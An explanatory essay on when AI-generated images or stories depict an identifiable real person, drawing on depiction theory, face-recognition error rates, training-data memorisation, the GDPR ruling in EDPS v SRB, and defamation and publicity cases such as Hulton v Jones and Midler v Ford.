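# When AI-Generated Output Depicts an Identifiable Real Person

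## What it means for generated output to depict a real person

Generative models produce new text, pictures, sound or video after training on large collections of existing material. Much of that material comes from people or concerns them, such as photographs, interviews, news reports and shop listings. The output is often about people too, some real and some invented. It is not always possible to tell which from the output alone, and the same face can be an invention in one setting and a portrait of a real person in another.

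Four sample outputs cover most of the difficulties:

- Output A is a realistic portrait made from the prompt "a middle-aged accountant".
- Output B is a portrait made from a prompt that contains a real person's name.
- Output C is a story about someone with no name, whose town, job and past the user has supplied.
- Output D is an edit of a photograph that the user has uploaded, with the clothes or the background changed.

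### Resemblance, reference and origin

Generated output can be connected to a real person in at least three ways. Resemblance means the output looks or sounds like the person, whatever the cause. Reference means the output is about the person, because of the request, a name, an uploaded photo or the context in which someone reads it. Origin means the model produced the output from the person's data, which it received in training or in the request. Whether the person is identifiable is a separate question. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out, either directly or by combining information, and each body of law sets its own test for this.

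Philosophers of art distinguished resemblance from reference long before image generators existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) sets out Nelson Goodman's arguments from 1968. Everything resembles itself perfectly, but hardly anything represents itself. A sitter resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, yet she does not represent it. A copy of a portrait usually looks more like the original painting than like the sitter, but it is not a picture of that painting. John Hyman later argued that resemblance helps explain how a picture presents someone, not whom it presents. Ivan Kramskoy's 1873 portrait of Tolstoy, dark-haired and seated, and Ilya Repin's 1901 portrait of him, grey-haired and standing, present him differently but refer to the same man.

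Wittgenstein held that the maker's intention determines whom a picture depicts. Goodman disagreed and held that only the marks on the surface and the conventions for reading them count. But on Goodman's view, a portrait would portray everyone who fits it equally well, and it is hard to see how anyone could paint an inaccurate portrait of a particular person. Every man with the jaw and glasses shown in output A would be a subject of the picture.

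Output A is better understood as what philosophers call a genre picture, which shows a kind of thing rather than a particular instance. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) draws the same distinction between a picture that stands for cats in general and one that stands for a particular cat. A real man may happen to look like the accountant, but the picture would only resemble him, not depict him. Hilary Putnam's example, discussed in *Depiction and Intention*, is an ant that crawls across sand and by chance leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The line does not depict Churchill, because there is no intention behind it and its only link to him is the likeness.

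However, an output can come to depict a real person after it is generated. *Depiction and Intention* allows that driftwood can become a depiction through the intentions of the person who finds and displays it. By the same reasoning, a user who notices that the accountant looks like her neighbour, and posts the picture under the neighbour's name, gives output A a subject it lacked when the model produced it, so a check at the time of generation cannot catch this.

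Origin most resembles the link between a photograph and whatever was in front of the lens. If a camera goes off when its owner drops it, the picture can still be of the owner's shoe, because light from the shoe caused the image. Footprints are an even purer case, since they would be evidence of the animal that made them even if they looked nothing like its feet. The accountant's face has this kind of causal origin in a very large number of training photographs, but if the model has blended them thoroughly, the face may not be of any one person.

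Image models sometimes fail to blend their training images. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) found that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" made Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image model, produce a real person's face. The likely source was online shops, which reuse one photograph of a person for many shirt designs. The output originates from a real person's image and resembles that person, but it doesn't refer to them, since the user asked for a shirt.

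Output B reverses this, because the name identifies the person and the face may be wrong. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that image models reproduce the actress Jodie Foster's face from her name, and invent a plausible face for the made-up name "Jolie Fuster". A model that does not recognise a real person's name can also invent a face, and the result, like a bad caricature, is about that person but looks like somebody else. Models do not always produce a likeness, even of famous people. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tested 14 models with prompts aimed at the actor Daniel Craig. Of 56 attempts, 7 ended in refusal, 19 produced his likeness, and 30 produced pictures without his likeness. Some of the prompts described Craig without naming him, so the last figure overstates how often a name alone fails to produce a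 likeness.

Output C has no face or voice to compare, so only the match between its details and someone's life can connect it to a real person. If the user typed in the facts of her former employer's career, the story refers to him and its likeness to him comes from her request. If she made everything up and a man in that town happens to match, he is in the same position as the accountant's double, except that his neighbours may well think the story is about him.

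Output D normally has all three ties, but an edit can remove them one at a time. If a user uploads her own photograph and asks for a stranger's face in the same pose, the output originates from her photograph but has little other connection to her. A face swap combines one person's body with another's face.

Generated pictures have also reopened the argument about whether depiction depends on intention. According to *Deepfakes and depiction* (2023), a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to, because the creator has control similar to a painter's. *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022) considers the position that a photograph is *of* Marx, a painting is *about* him, and a picture from the image generator Midjourney merely resembles him. Magnus (2024), in *Generative AI and Photographic Transparency*, notes that generated images are like photographs in that the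 resemblance does not depend on the user's beliefs. For example, a user who believes Marx was clean-shaven will presumably still get a picture of him with a beard.

In *Depiction and synthetic images*, Masotti (2026) argues that AI images are strong counterexamples to the view that depiction requires the maker to have a relevant intention, and finds none of the available repairs to that view satisfactory. One repair holds that synthetic images depict nothing, which Masotti thinks has counterintuitive consequences for ethics. That seems right, since a woman whose name someone typed in to obtain a sexual picture has a complaint under any theory of depiction. In practice, it helps to ask about resemblance, reference and origin separately, because each calls for different evidence and none requires a finished theory.

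### How a model makes a face

Many image generators are diffusion models, which Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe as nothing more than image denoisers. In training, a program takes a clean picture *x* and some random noise *ε* and mixes them:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number *a* runs from 1, which leaves the picture untouched, down to 0, which leaves only noise. A neural network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to remove some of it, adds a controlled amount of new noise, and repeats until an image remains. A list of numbers computed from the prompt's words guides the denoising.

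Different starting noise therefore gives a different accountant, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the face. The program doesn't look up a photograph as it works. What it has learned about faces is spread through the network's parameters, which makes it hard to tell from a single picture where a face came from. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "A Photograph of Barack Obama", the result was entirely recognisable but not a near-copy of any training image. That new picture came from many photographs of Obama, whereas the accountant comes from photographs of many different people.

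### How software compares faces

A face recogniser turns a picture of a face into a face embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that pictures of the same person get similar lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the training in its simplest form: given two pictures of one person, the program adjusts the network to raise their similarity score, and given pictures of two people, to lower it. The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. For embeddings *u* and *v* it is

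cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where the top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0.

A score above a set threshold counts as "same person," and a score below it counts as "different people." *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) reports a threshold of only 0.2316, and the most similar pairs of different real people scored above it.

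Two error rates describe a recogniser at a given threshold, and Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* gives the standard definitions. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the recogniser wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's recogniser at its default confidence threshold of 80%, it matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as policing.

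Face recognisers have become very accurate on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system in US government tests as of March 2026, comparing mugshots at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, missed a true match about once in 500 attempts. When kiosk pictures were compared with a gallery (the set of known faces) of visa photographs, misses rose to about one in 30. False match rates also differ between demographic groups. For the top system of March 2025, the FMR was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, though estimates for such narrow groups are noisy.

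An operator cannot judge from FMR alone how far to trust an alarm. They also need precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the system flags. Suppose a company compares 100,000 generated portraits with a photograph of one woman, and 100 of the portraits show her. A recogniser with an FMR of 0.1% wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,900. If it also flags 90 of the 100 that show her, its recall is 90%, but only 90 of its roughly 190 alarms are correct, a precision of 47%. Searching a large gallery further increases the chance of a false match.

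All of this measures only resemblance. A high score cannot show that a picture is about someone, or that the model was trained on their photographs. There is also no agreed score at which resemblance becomes identification. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law in England and Wales and the United States, finds that existing guidance does not specify how similar an output must be to its target, which features count, or whether software has to agree with a human investigator. The study cites research in which human judgements of identity differed from computed similarity, and forensic work that identifies people by tattoos, skin marks and the veins of the hand, which a face embedding does not capture. It also notes that face swaps and edits like output D may carry a real likeness because of how they are made, while the boundary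 for fully synthetic pictures is much less certain.

### Why the answer matters

Whether the person depicted is real matters most clearly for sexual imagery. Mai and colleagues cite a count of more than 40 million unique monthly visitors to websites that "nudify" pictures of real people. The laws they examine cover intimate imagery of an adult only if the adult is real and identifiable. Where possession is an offence, a file's legality may therefore depend on whether its subject exists. Sexual images of children are partly an exception, since some legal definitions cover a wholly fictional child.

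Whether an output depicts a real person can matter even when the picture is innocuous, because the person may not have consented to it. The person in the T-shirt photograph may have agreed to appear in a shop's catalogue, but as Yarkoni and colleagues point out, people who consent to one use of their photographs may neither expect nor approve of another. They can object on these grounds if the output resembles them and derives from their photograph, even if it doesn't refer to them.

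False allegations mostly depend on reference. If output C describes its bookkeeper as a convicted thief, and readers in the town recognise a real bookkeeper, he suffers whether or not the user had him in mind. Mistaken matching can also lead to accusations. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after facial recognition software listed him as a possible match for an assault suspect. His arrest was one of at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. The image in his case was a grainy photograph, not a generated picture, but anyone who runs output A through a face recogniser and announces a name also risks accusing the wrong person.

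Overly cautious rules also block legitimate uses. A model that refuses every prompt containing a name will refuse political cartoons, a school project on Karl Marx and a birthday portrait of the user's own father. A model that refuses to draw any face closely matching a living person's could hardly draw a realistic face, because strangers resemble one another closely enough to pass the usual thresholds for a match. A similar rule for fiction would block many believable characters, since a character with a town, a job and a past will often fit a real person.

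## The European data protection test: the SRB judgment and generated images

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". If a generated picture or story meets this definition, whoever decides why and how to use it (the "controller") must have a legal ground for using it, inform the person it depicts, and deal with requests to correct or erase it. The GDPR does not apply to output outside the definition, even if the face closely resembles a real person's.

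The most important recent ruling on the definition of personal data is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *EDPS v SRB*, which did not involve images or AI. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether comments from a failed bank's shareholders were still personal data once a code had replaced each name. The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, which binds the EU's own institutions, but the Court reads that regulation's definition in the same way as the GDPR's. The accompanying recital (explanatory note) also corresponds to Recital 26 of the GDPR.

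### The parts of the definition

The phrase "any information" in the definition of personal data covers almost everything. The Court of Justice has held that it includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. A picture, a cloned voice or a paragraph of fiction can all qualify, so most disputes are about the rest of the definition.

Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A story about a man's dismissal relates to him through its content. A staff profile that a manager orders to help decide whom to dismiss also relates to the staff through its purpose. A picture of an invented woman might relate to a real woman through its effect, if her colleagues mistake it for her and treat her differently. That last example goes further than the cases the Court cited, none of which involved a mistaken likeness.

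The same information can relate to two people. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a professional examination, the Court found that an examiner's comments related both to the candidate, whose answers they assessed, and to the examiner, whose opinion they expressed.

A natural person is a living human being. The GDPR therefore does not protect companies or dead people, although member states may make their own rules about the dead.

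The person must also be identified or identifiable, "directly or indirectly", but nobody needs to know their name. The definition gives examples of what might identify someone: a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. A face is a physical factor, and a job in a particular town is an economic and social one.

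Almost anyone is identifiable to an investigator with unlimited time, so Recital 26 counts only the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person, such as singling someone out. This likelihood depends on objective factors such as the cost and time of identification, the technology available at the time of processing and how that technology is developing. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court held that a means falls outside the test if the real risk of identification is insignificant, because the law prohibits using the means or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Whether the same data are anonymous can therefore change over time. A few details about an unnamed man may have been anonymous when a stranger needed weeks to trace him, but may no longer be now that language models have made such searches quick and inexpensive.

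The controller does not have to hold the identifying information itself. The precedent is *Breyer* (2016), in which websites run by German federal bodies stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The website operator could not name the visitors, but their internet providers could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had legal means of getting the extra information from the provider.

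### Coded comments from a bank's shareholders

The Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged its sale and then had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation. The SRB invited them to comment. They first registered with proof of their identity and holdings, and later answered seven questions on an online form. Each comment received a random 33-digit code, and the staff who read the comments could not see the register of names.

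The Court's judgment records that 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, most of them identical to others. In June 2019 the SRB passed 1,104 comments to Deloitte, the firm that had valued the bank. Deloitte received the text and the codes, but only the SRB could match a code to a name. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation, which means that the controller separates data from the information that would identify people and takes measures to keep the two apart.

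Some of the shareholders and creditors then complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agreed. The SRB argued that the data it had sent Deloitte was anonymous. In 2023 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled the EDPS's decision. The EDPS appealed, and the Court of Justice ruled on three points.

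The first question was whether the comments related to the people who wrote them. The General Court had required the EDPS to examine the comments' content, purpose and effect. The Court of Justice held that this was unnecessary, because an opinion expresses a person's thinking and is therefore closely linked to that person. By the same reasoning, an opinion that a user types into a chatbot relates to the user. An opinion that a model makes up and attributes to a real woman does not express her thinking, but it can still relate to her through its content, which is a claim about what she thinks.

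The second point matters most for generated images. The Court held that the same coded comments could be personal data for one holder and not for another, rejecting the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal data as long as a key exists somewhere. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by cross-checking against other information. The Court added that an organisation cannot carry out some of its legal duties, such as informing people, if it has no way of knowing who they are. It did not decide whether Deloitte could in fact have identified anyone.

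In a 2023 case about vehicle data, the Court held that impersonal data can become personal when the controller makes them available to people who have the means to identify someone. The data are then personal for those people and, indirectly, for the controller, so the controller cannot avoid the law simply by sharing the data. The Court applied this rule to coded data in *EDPS v SRB*. If a controller cannot rule out that the recipients could reasonably trace the person, the data count as personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipients do with them.

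The third point was whose ability to identify the authors matters for the duty to inform. The SRB argued that it was Deloitte's, but the Court looked at whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments. People need to know who will receive their information before they decide whether to give it, so what a recipient can work out later makes no difference. Since the SRB could identify every author, it should have mentioned Deloitte as a possible recipient. The Court therefore allowed the EDPS's appeal, though it rejected the EDPS's argument about coded data, and sent the case back to the General Court to decide the SRB's remaining complaint about good administration.

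### The supervisor's objection

At the hearing, the EDPS warned that judging identifiability separately for each holder would make it too easy to anonymise data. An organisation could give the names in its records to one company and everything else to another, then claim that the second company held no personal data. The status of the data would also depend on countless possible recipients, whose resources nobody could foresee. Regulators who had to prove that a given recipient could identify people would need to know more about its software than they realistically can. The EDPS instead wanted the controller to prove that the risk of identification was insignificant.

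It wanted the Court to look at the whole context, in which the SRB and Deloitte were working under contract for the same purpose and the SRB had shared everything except the list of names. It told the Court that treating information as personal whenever someone could conceivably connect it to a person would make data protection law "borderless and unenforceable".

Commentators have mostly noticed the other side of the ruling, as in Chiara's (2025) case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*. But the Court's rule about onward transfers answers part of the objection. The developer of a public image generator can rarely rule out that a user, or someone the user sends the picture to, knows the person in it, so the two approaches will often give the same answer for that developer. They differ more for a contractor that checks pictures without names and never passes them on. Under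 the Court's approach, that contractor may have no data protection duties, and the EDPS had reason to worry about how a regulator would verify that the contractor could not identify anyone.

### Outputs A to D: identifiable to whom?

Under the Court's approach, the same generated output can be personal data for one party and not for another. The table applies this approach to the four sample outputs, without assuming that the user has published anything. Its conclusions are inferences from the case law, since none of the rulings above concerned generated material.

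| Output | The developer | The user | An acquaintance who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: portrait of "a middle-aged accountant" | No one to identify, unless the model has reproduced a real face | No one, unless the user connects the face with someone | May wrongly think they recognise someone |
| B: portrait from a real person's name | Yes, if the request singles out one person | Usually yes | Yes, from a caption or a good likeness |
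| C: story with a town, a job and a past | Possibly, by searching for the details | Yes, if the user based it on someone | Often, from the details alone |
| D: edit of an uploaded photograph | Often, from the photograph or the user's account | Usually yes | Yes, if the face or another recognisable feature remains |

The Latvian data protection authority considered pictures like output A in July 2025. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 July 2025* (2025) reports the authority's view that someone who generates an image from scratch, with keywords such as "children playing", does not process personal data, because the image does not refer to a specific real person. The authority made an exception for images based on a particular person's photograph or a description of their appearance. Generating and publishing such an image may count as processing personal data if someone later associates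 it with an identifiable person. Privacy Daily's *Latvian DPA* (2025) adds that the authority recommended AI images to people who need an illustration but do not want to risk violating anyone's rights.

That is a sensible starting point, but a prompt that doesn't mention anyone can still produce a picture of a real person. The T-shirt prompt that produced a real person's face would pass the Latvian test on its wording, even though that person's friends could recognise them. The developer may not know this has happened, and the user has no reason to suspect it.

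The exception also leaves out the user who posts the accountant's portrait under her neighbour's name. She used neither a photograph nor a description of the neighbour to make it. The GDPR's definition covers the post anyway, because the name identifies the neighbour and the picture is now information about him. The user is the obvious controller because she chose to publish it. Before the name was attached, the neighbour's resemblance to the picture probably did not make it his personal data.

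Regulators apply a similar test to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024. Under its test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, and that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Authorities assess these risks case by case, again considering the means reasonably likely to be used. The T-shirt prompt is an example of a query that produces personal data without the user intending it. A model built to imitate one person's voice from recordings clearly fails the test.

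In output B, the name is the main identifier. A common name may not single anyone out until the user adds an employer or a town. If the request does single someone out, the developer can link the picture to that person because it holds both the request and the picture, much as the SRB held both its register and the comments. Suppose the model had not learned the name and generated a fictional face, and the user sends only the picture to a stranger. The stranger cannot identify the person from it, so the picture can be personal data for the developer and the user but not for the stranger.

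The invented face is false information about the person, but it is still personal data. Article 4(1) does not require the information to be true, and the opinions and assessments that the Court counts as personal data are often mistaken. The law also gives people a right to have their personal data corrected, which would be pointless if inaccurate data were not personal data. The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, depends on this point. The false information must still relate to a real person, which an invented biography under an invented name does not.

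For output C, the closest precedent is *OC v Commission*. The EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release about a researcher without naming her. The office knew who she was, but the Court of Justice still examined whether readers could reasonably identify her by combining the statements with information on the internet. The EDPS stressed in its pleading that those readers included journalists. The equivalent readers of output C are the people in the employer's town, some of whom could identify the employer without searching the internet. If the user based the story on her former employer, the story is personal data for the user. It may also be personal data for the developer, which supplied it to someone who knew whom it described.

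The law is less clear when the user invented everything and a local man happens to match. The details may make him easy to find, but the law also requires the story to relate to him. In *OC* and *EDPS v SRB*, the information came from or concerned real people from the start. A coincidental match probably does not make the story his personal data until someone presents it as an account of his life.

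The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends using the motivated intruder test to judge whether people are identifiable. The tester imagines someone who knows nothing about the person but wants to identify them. This intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who might know more or advertise for information. They do not have specialist skills such as hacking or commit crimes such as burglary. If such an intruder would probably succeed, the data are not anonymous. For output C, a tester would search using the town, the job and the past, and see whether only one man fits.

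The test suits developers because they can run it without knowing anyone in the story. It is worse at showing whether acquaintances could identify someone, because they know things that no public source contains. Every guest at a wedding may be able to identify a bookkeeper from a sentence about him singing at his daughter's wedding, even if an outsider could not. A tester therefore needs to consider separately who is likely to read the output and what they already know.

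Output D differs from the others because the user uploads a photograph to generate it. If the photograph is of herself, the company collects personal data from her, and the Court's ruling on the duty to inform should also apply to the matching duty in the GDPR. The company has to tell her at that point who may receive the picture, and it could not leave out a contractor just because the contractor receives only cropped images with code numbers. If she uploads a photograph of someone else, a separate article of the GDPR sets the rules for informing that person. The user may have no duties if her use is purely personal, because the GDPR exempts household activity, but the exemption does not cover the company.

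In January 2026 the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published guidance on such uploads, *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial*. It separates visible risks, such as sexualised images, false associations and pictures that are hard to remove once they spread, from invisible ones. Alston Privacy's *Spanish DPA Highlights Privacy Risks in GenAI Content Creation* summarises the invisible risks: a platform may store the photograph indefinitely, reuse it for purposes the person does not know about, or pass it through a long chain of suppliers. People who do not know that a company has their photograph cannot ask for its deletion. As ECIJA's *Spain* (2026) notes, the authority sees harm even when nobody publishes the result. If an edit replaces the face, the output may identify no one, but the original photograph can remain on the company's servers as personal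 data.

Regulators outside the EU share many of these concerns. On 23 February 2026, 61 authorities, including the ICO and the EDPB, issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) in response to systems that generate realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent. They called for safeguards against the misuse of personal information and against non-consensual intimate imagery, openness about what the systems can do, quick removal of harmful content on request, and stronger protection for children. The statement treats generated content as something that can involve personal information and notes that legal requirements vary between countries. It does not define "identifiable" or give developers a test for whether output C is about a real person.

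### The proposal to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the Commission presented the change as taking account of *EDPS v SRB*. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could.

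The proposal went further than the judgment by providing that information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. In the vehicle case and in *EDPS v SRB*, a recipient's ability to do so could make the data personal for the organisation that supplied it. Under the Commission's wording, the developer in output C could argue that it had no means of identifying the bookkeeper and that what the user or the town knew was irrelevant.

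The EDPS, the EDPB and the member states opposed the change. A draft from February 2026 had already removed it, and the Council of the EU announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that it would also clarify when someone counts as identifiable. The European Parliament had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin, and it had not done so by 22 October, so the definition in Article 4(1) remained in force.

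## Recognition in defamation and likeness law: from Artemus Jones to deepfake statutes

Data protection law applies if someone could reasonably work out whom a picture or story concerns, while defamation cases turn on whom readers would take it to be about. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation (libel, if it is in print or a picture), and claimants must prove that the statement refers to them. English lawyers call this requirement "reference", and for more than a century they have argued about works whose makers named nobody or had no real person in mind.

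Many American states also recognise a right of publicity, which *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2016) describes as protection against the unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity. An advertiser can infringe it without making a false claim if the advertisement brings the person to mind. Legislators have recently added deepfake statutes that set their own tests.

### An invented name and a stranger's photograph

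In 1908 the British newspaper *Sunday Chronicle* printed a sketch of English holidaymakers misbehaving at a French seaside resort. One of them, a churchwarden from Peckham called "Artemus Jones", was there with a woman other than his wife. The writer had made him up, but a real Artemus Jones, an unmarried barrister who did not live in Peckham, sued the publisher. People who knew him testified that they had thought the article was about him, and the jury awarded him £1,750.

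In *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909), the publisher appealed on the ground that nobody at the newspaper had meant to refer to the barrister Artemus Jones. The House of Lords dismissed the appeal. Lord Loreburn held that a libel consists of words that others who know the circumstances would reasonably think defamatory of the claimant, whatever the writer intended "in his own breast".

Loreburn also approved the trial judge's instructions to the jury. The jurors had to decide whether sensible readers would take the Jones in the article for an imaginary type, like the hypocrite Pecksniff in Dickens. If so, the barrister had no claim. If readers would think the article described a real person, it was enough that people who knew of the barrister would think he was that person.

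Lord Shaw added that the same rule applies to people whom an article describes but does not name, which makes the case relevant to output C. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton had dissented in the Court of Appeal partly because of this consequence. He thought a name was a weak way to identify anyone, since so many people share one, and he worried about descriptions that consist only of circumstances. A careful writer can look up a name in a directory but has no similar way to check whether a description matches a real person's life.

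Later English judges extended the rule. In *Newstead v London Express* (1940), a newspaper had accurately reported the bigamy of Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old man from Camberwell. Another Harold Newstead of about the same age lived in Camberwell, and the Court of Appeal held that a true statement about one man could libel the other. Sir Wilfrid Greene reasoned that the risk of coincidence should fall on whoever publishes the words, not on the innocent person they appear to describe. In *Morgan v Odhams Press* (1971), the House of Lords held that an article can refer to someone even if nothing in its text points to them, provided readers with special knowledge would reasonably make the connection. Lord Reid noted that a malicious writer might otherwise disguise a libel so that only the victim's acquaintances understood it.

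These cases all involved words. In *O'Shea v. MGN Ltd and others* (2001), the High Court had to decide whether the rule also applied to pictures. In the summer of 2000, the *Sunday Mirror* ran an advertisement for a pornographic internet service in five consecutive issues. The advertisement included a photograph of a glamour model, called Miss E in the judgment, who had consented to its publication. Kerry O'Shea, a 24-year-old with no connection to the service, looked so much like Miss E that relatives and a family friend who saw the photograph thought it showed O'Shea.

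Mr Justice Morland accepted that a jury could find the advertisement referred to O'Shea. The test was whether a sensible reader who knew what she looked like would reasonably conclude that she was the woman in the picture. He also accepted that the publishers' innocence was no defence under the existing English cases. O'Shea lost because of Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression and allows only restrictions that meet a pressing social need and are proportionate to it.

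Morland saw no pressing need for liability, because the lawyers had found only two similar claims anywhere in the previous hundred years, and both had failed. He also thought liability would put an impossible burden on publishers. Newspapers print pictures of looters, football hooligans and people leaving court with criminal defendants, and they cannot check whether each person looks like somebody else.

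Jones and O'Shea therefore had equally good evidence that people recognised them. Their results differed because the *Sunday Chronicle* could have discovered the real Artemus Jones, who had written for the paper under that name, whereas Morland considered it impossible to discover whether Miss E had a double. That was a fair assumption in 2001. Today a publisher could run the photograph through a face search engine, but it may return many strangers and still miss someone with no pictures online.

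The ruling is hard on O'Shea, whose embarrassment was as real as Jones's. Greene's principle about coincidence would have favoured her, since the publishers circulated the picture and she did nothing. Morland left a remedy only for people whose doubles a publisher uses deliberately, through malicious falsehood, a separate wrong that depends on the publisher's state of mind. In English law, a publisher's intention may therefore decide the case when a photograph points to the wrong person, although it is irrelevant when a name or description does.

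### The American rule and its treatment of fiction

American courts require a defamatory statement to be "of and concerning" the claimant. The Supreme Court gave this requirement constitutional force in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over an advertisement that criticised the police but did not name him. The Court held that a jury could not treat criticism of the police as an attack on Sullivan merely because he supervised them.

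Under the general test in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, a statement concerns the person its recipient believes the speaker meant. That belief must be either correct or a reasonable mistake.

American law is close to the English rule here, and the main difference is fault. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability without fault on publishers and broadcasters, so a private claimant normally has to prove at least negligence. The *Sunday Chronicle* might still have lost in America because it had overlooked a former contributor, but a writer with no reason to suspect that the real Jones existed would have a good defence.

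Calling a work fiction does not prevent a claim. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), the novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell had attended nude group therapy run by the psychologist Paul Bindrim, after signing a promise not to write about it. The therapist in her novel had a different name and professional title, and his hair was long and white, while Bindrim's was short. A California appeal court upheld the jury's finding that the character was Bindrim. The court asked whether a reasonable reader would understand the character to be the claimant, acting as the book described. Several people had recognised him, and scenes in the novel closely followed recordings of his sessions.

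New York judges were stricter in *Springer v. Viking Press* (1982). Lisa Springer, a former girlfriend of the novelist, shared a first name, a build and some of her background with a character who worked as a prostitute. The court dismissed her claim because their lives were otherwise so different. It required a match so close that a reader who knew the real woman would have no difficulty linking her with the character. In *Clare v. Farrell* (1947), a newspaperman called Bernard Clare sued over a novel whose hero had the same name. The author had never heard of him, and a federal judge in Minnesota rejected the claim.

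These rules are awkward for people who recognise themselves in fiction, who must show both that the character is enough like them for readers to make the connection and that the damaging parts are false. A novelist can weaken the first argument by adding differences, but a disreputable difference may itself be the libel. Springer lost because her life was unlike the character's, even though she was complaining about those differences. The court in *Bindrim* dealt with this problem better because it had recordings as evidence of where the character came from as well as how similar he was to the plaintiff.

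### Likeness without a face

The right of publicity does not depend on a false statement, so courts have had to decide how much of a person's identity an advertiser can use. In the Ninth Circuit case *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency had asked whether the singer Bette Midler would take part in a television commercial for a car, and her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Many listeners thought they were hearing Midler.

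California's publicity statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, did not help Midler. It covers a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness", but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, and the court read "likeness" to mean a visual image. Midler could still sue under judge-made law. The court held that it is wrongful for advertisers to deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It expressly declined to forbid every imitation of a voice in an advertisement.

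The judges relied on an earlier case in which a cigarette company had used a photograph of the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher's car. His face was not visible and the company had changed the car's number, but some viewers recognised the car's colour and decoration and correctly concluded that he was inside. That photograph came from a real scene with Motschenbacher in it, whereas in *Midler* the only connection to her was an imitation and the advertiser's wish to make people think of her.

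Four years later the same court went further in *White v. Samsung*, which Beebe reprints. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, had not agreed to it. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but that a jury could find that Samsung had appropriated her identity under judge-made law.

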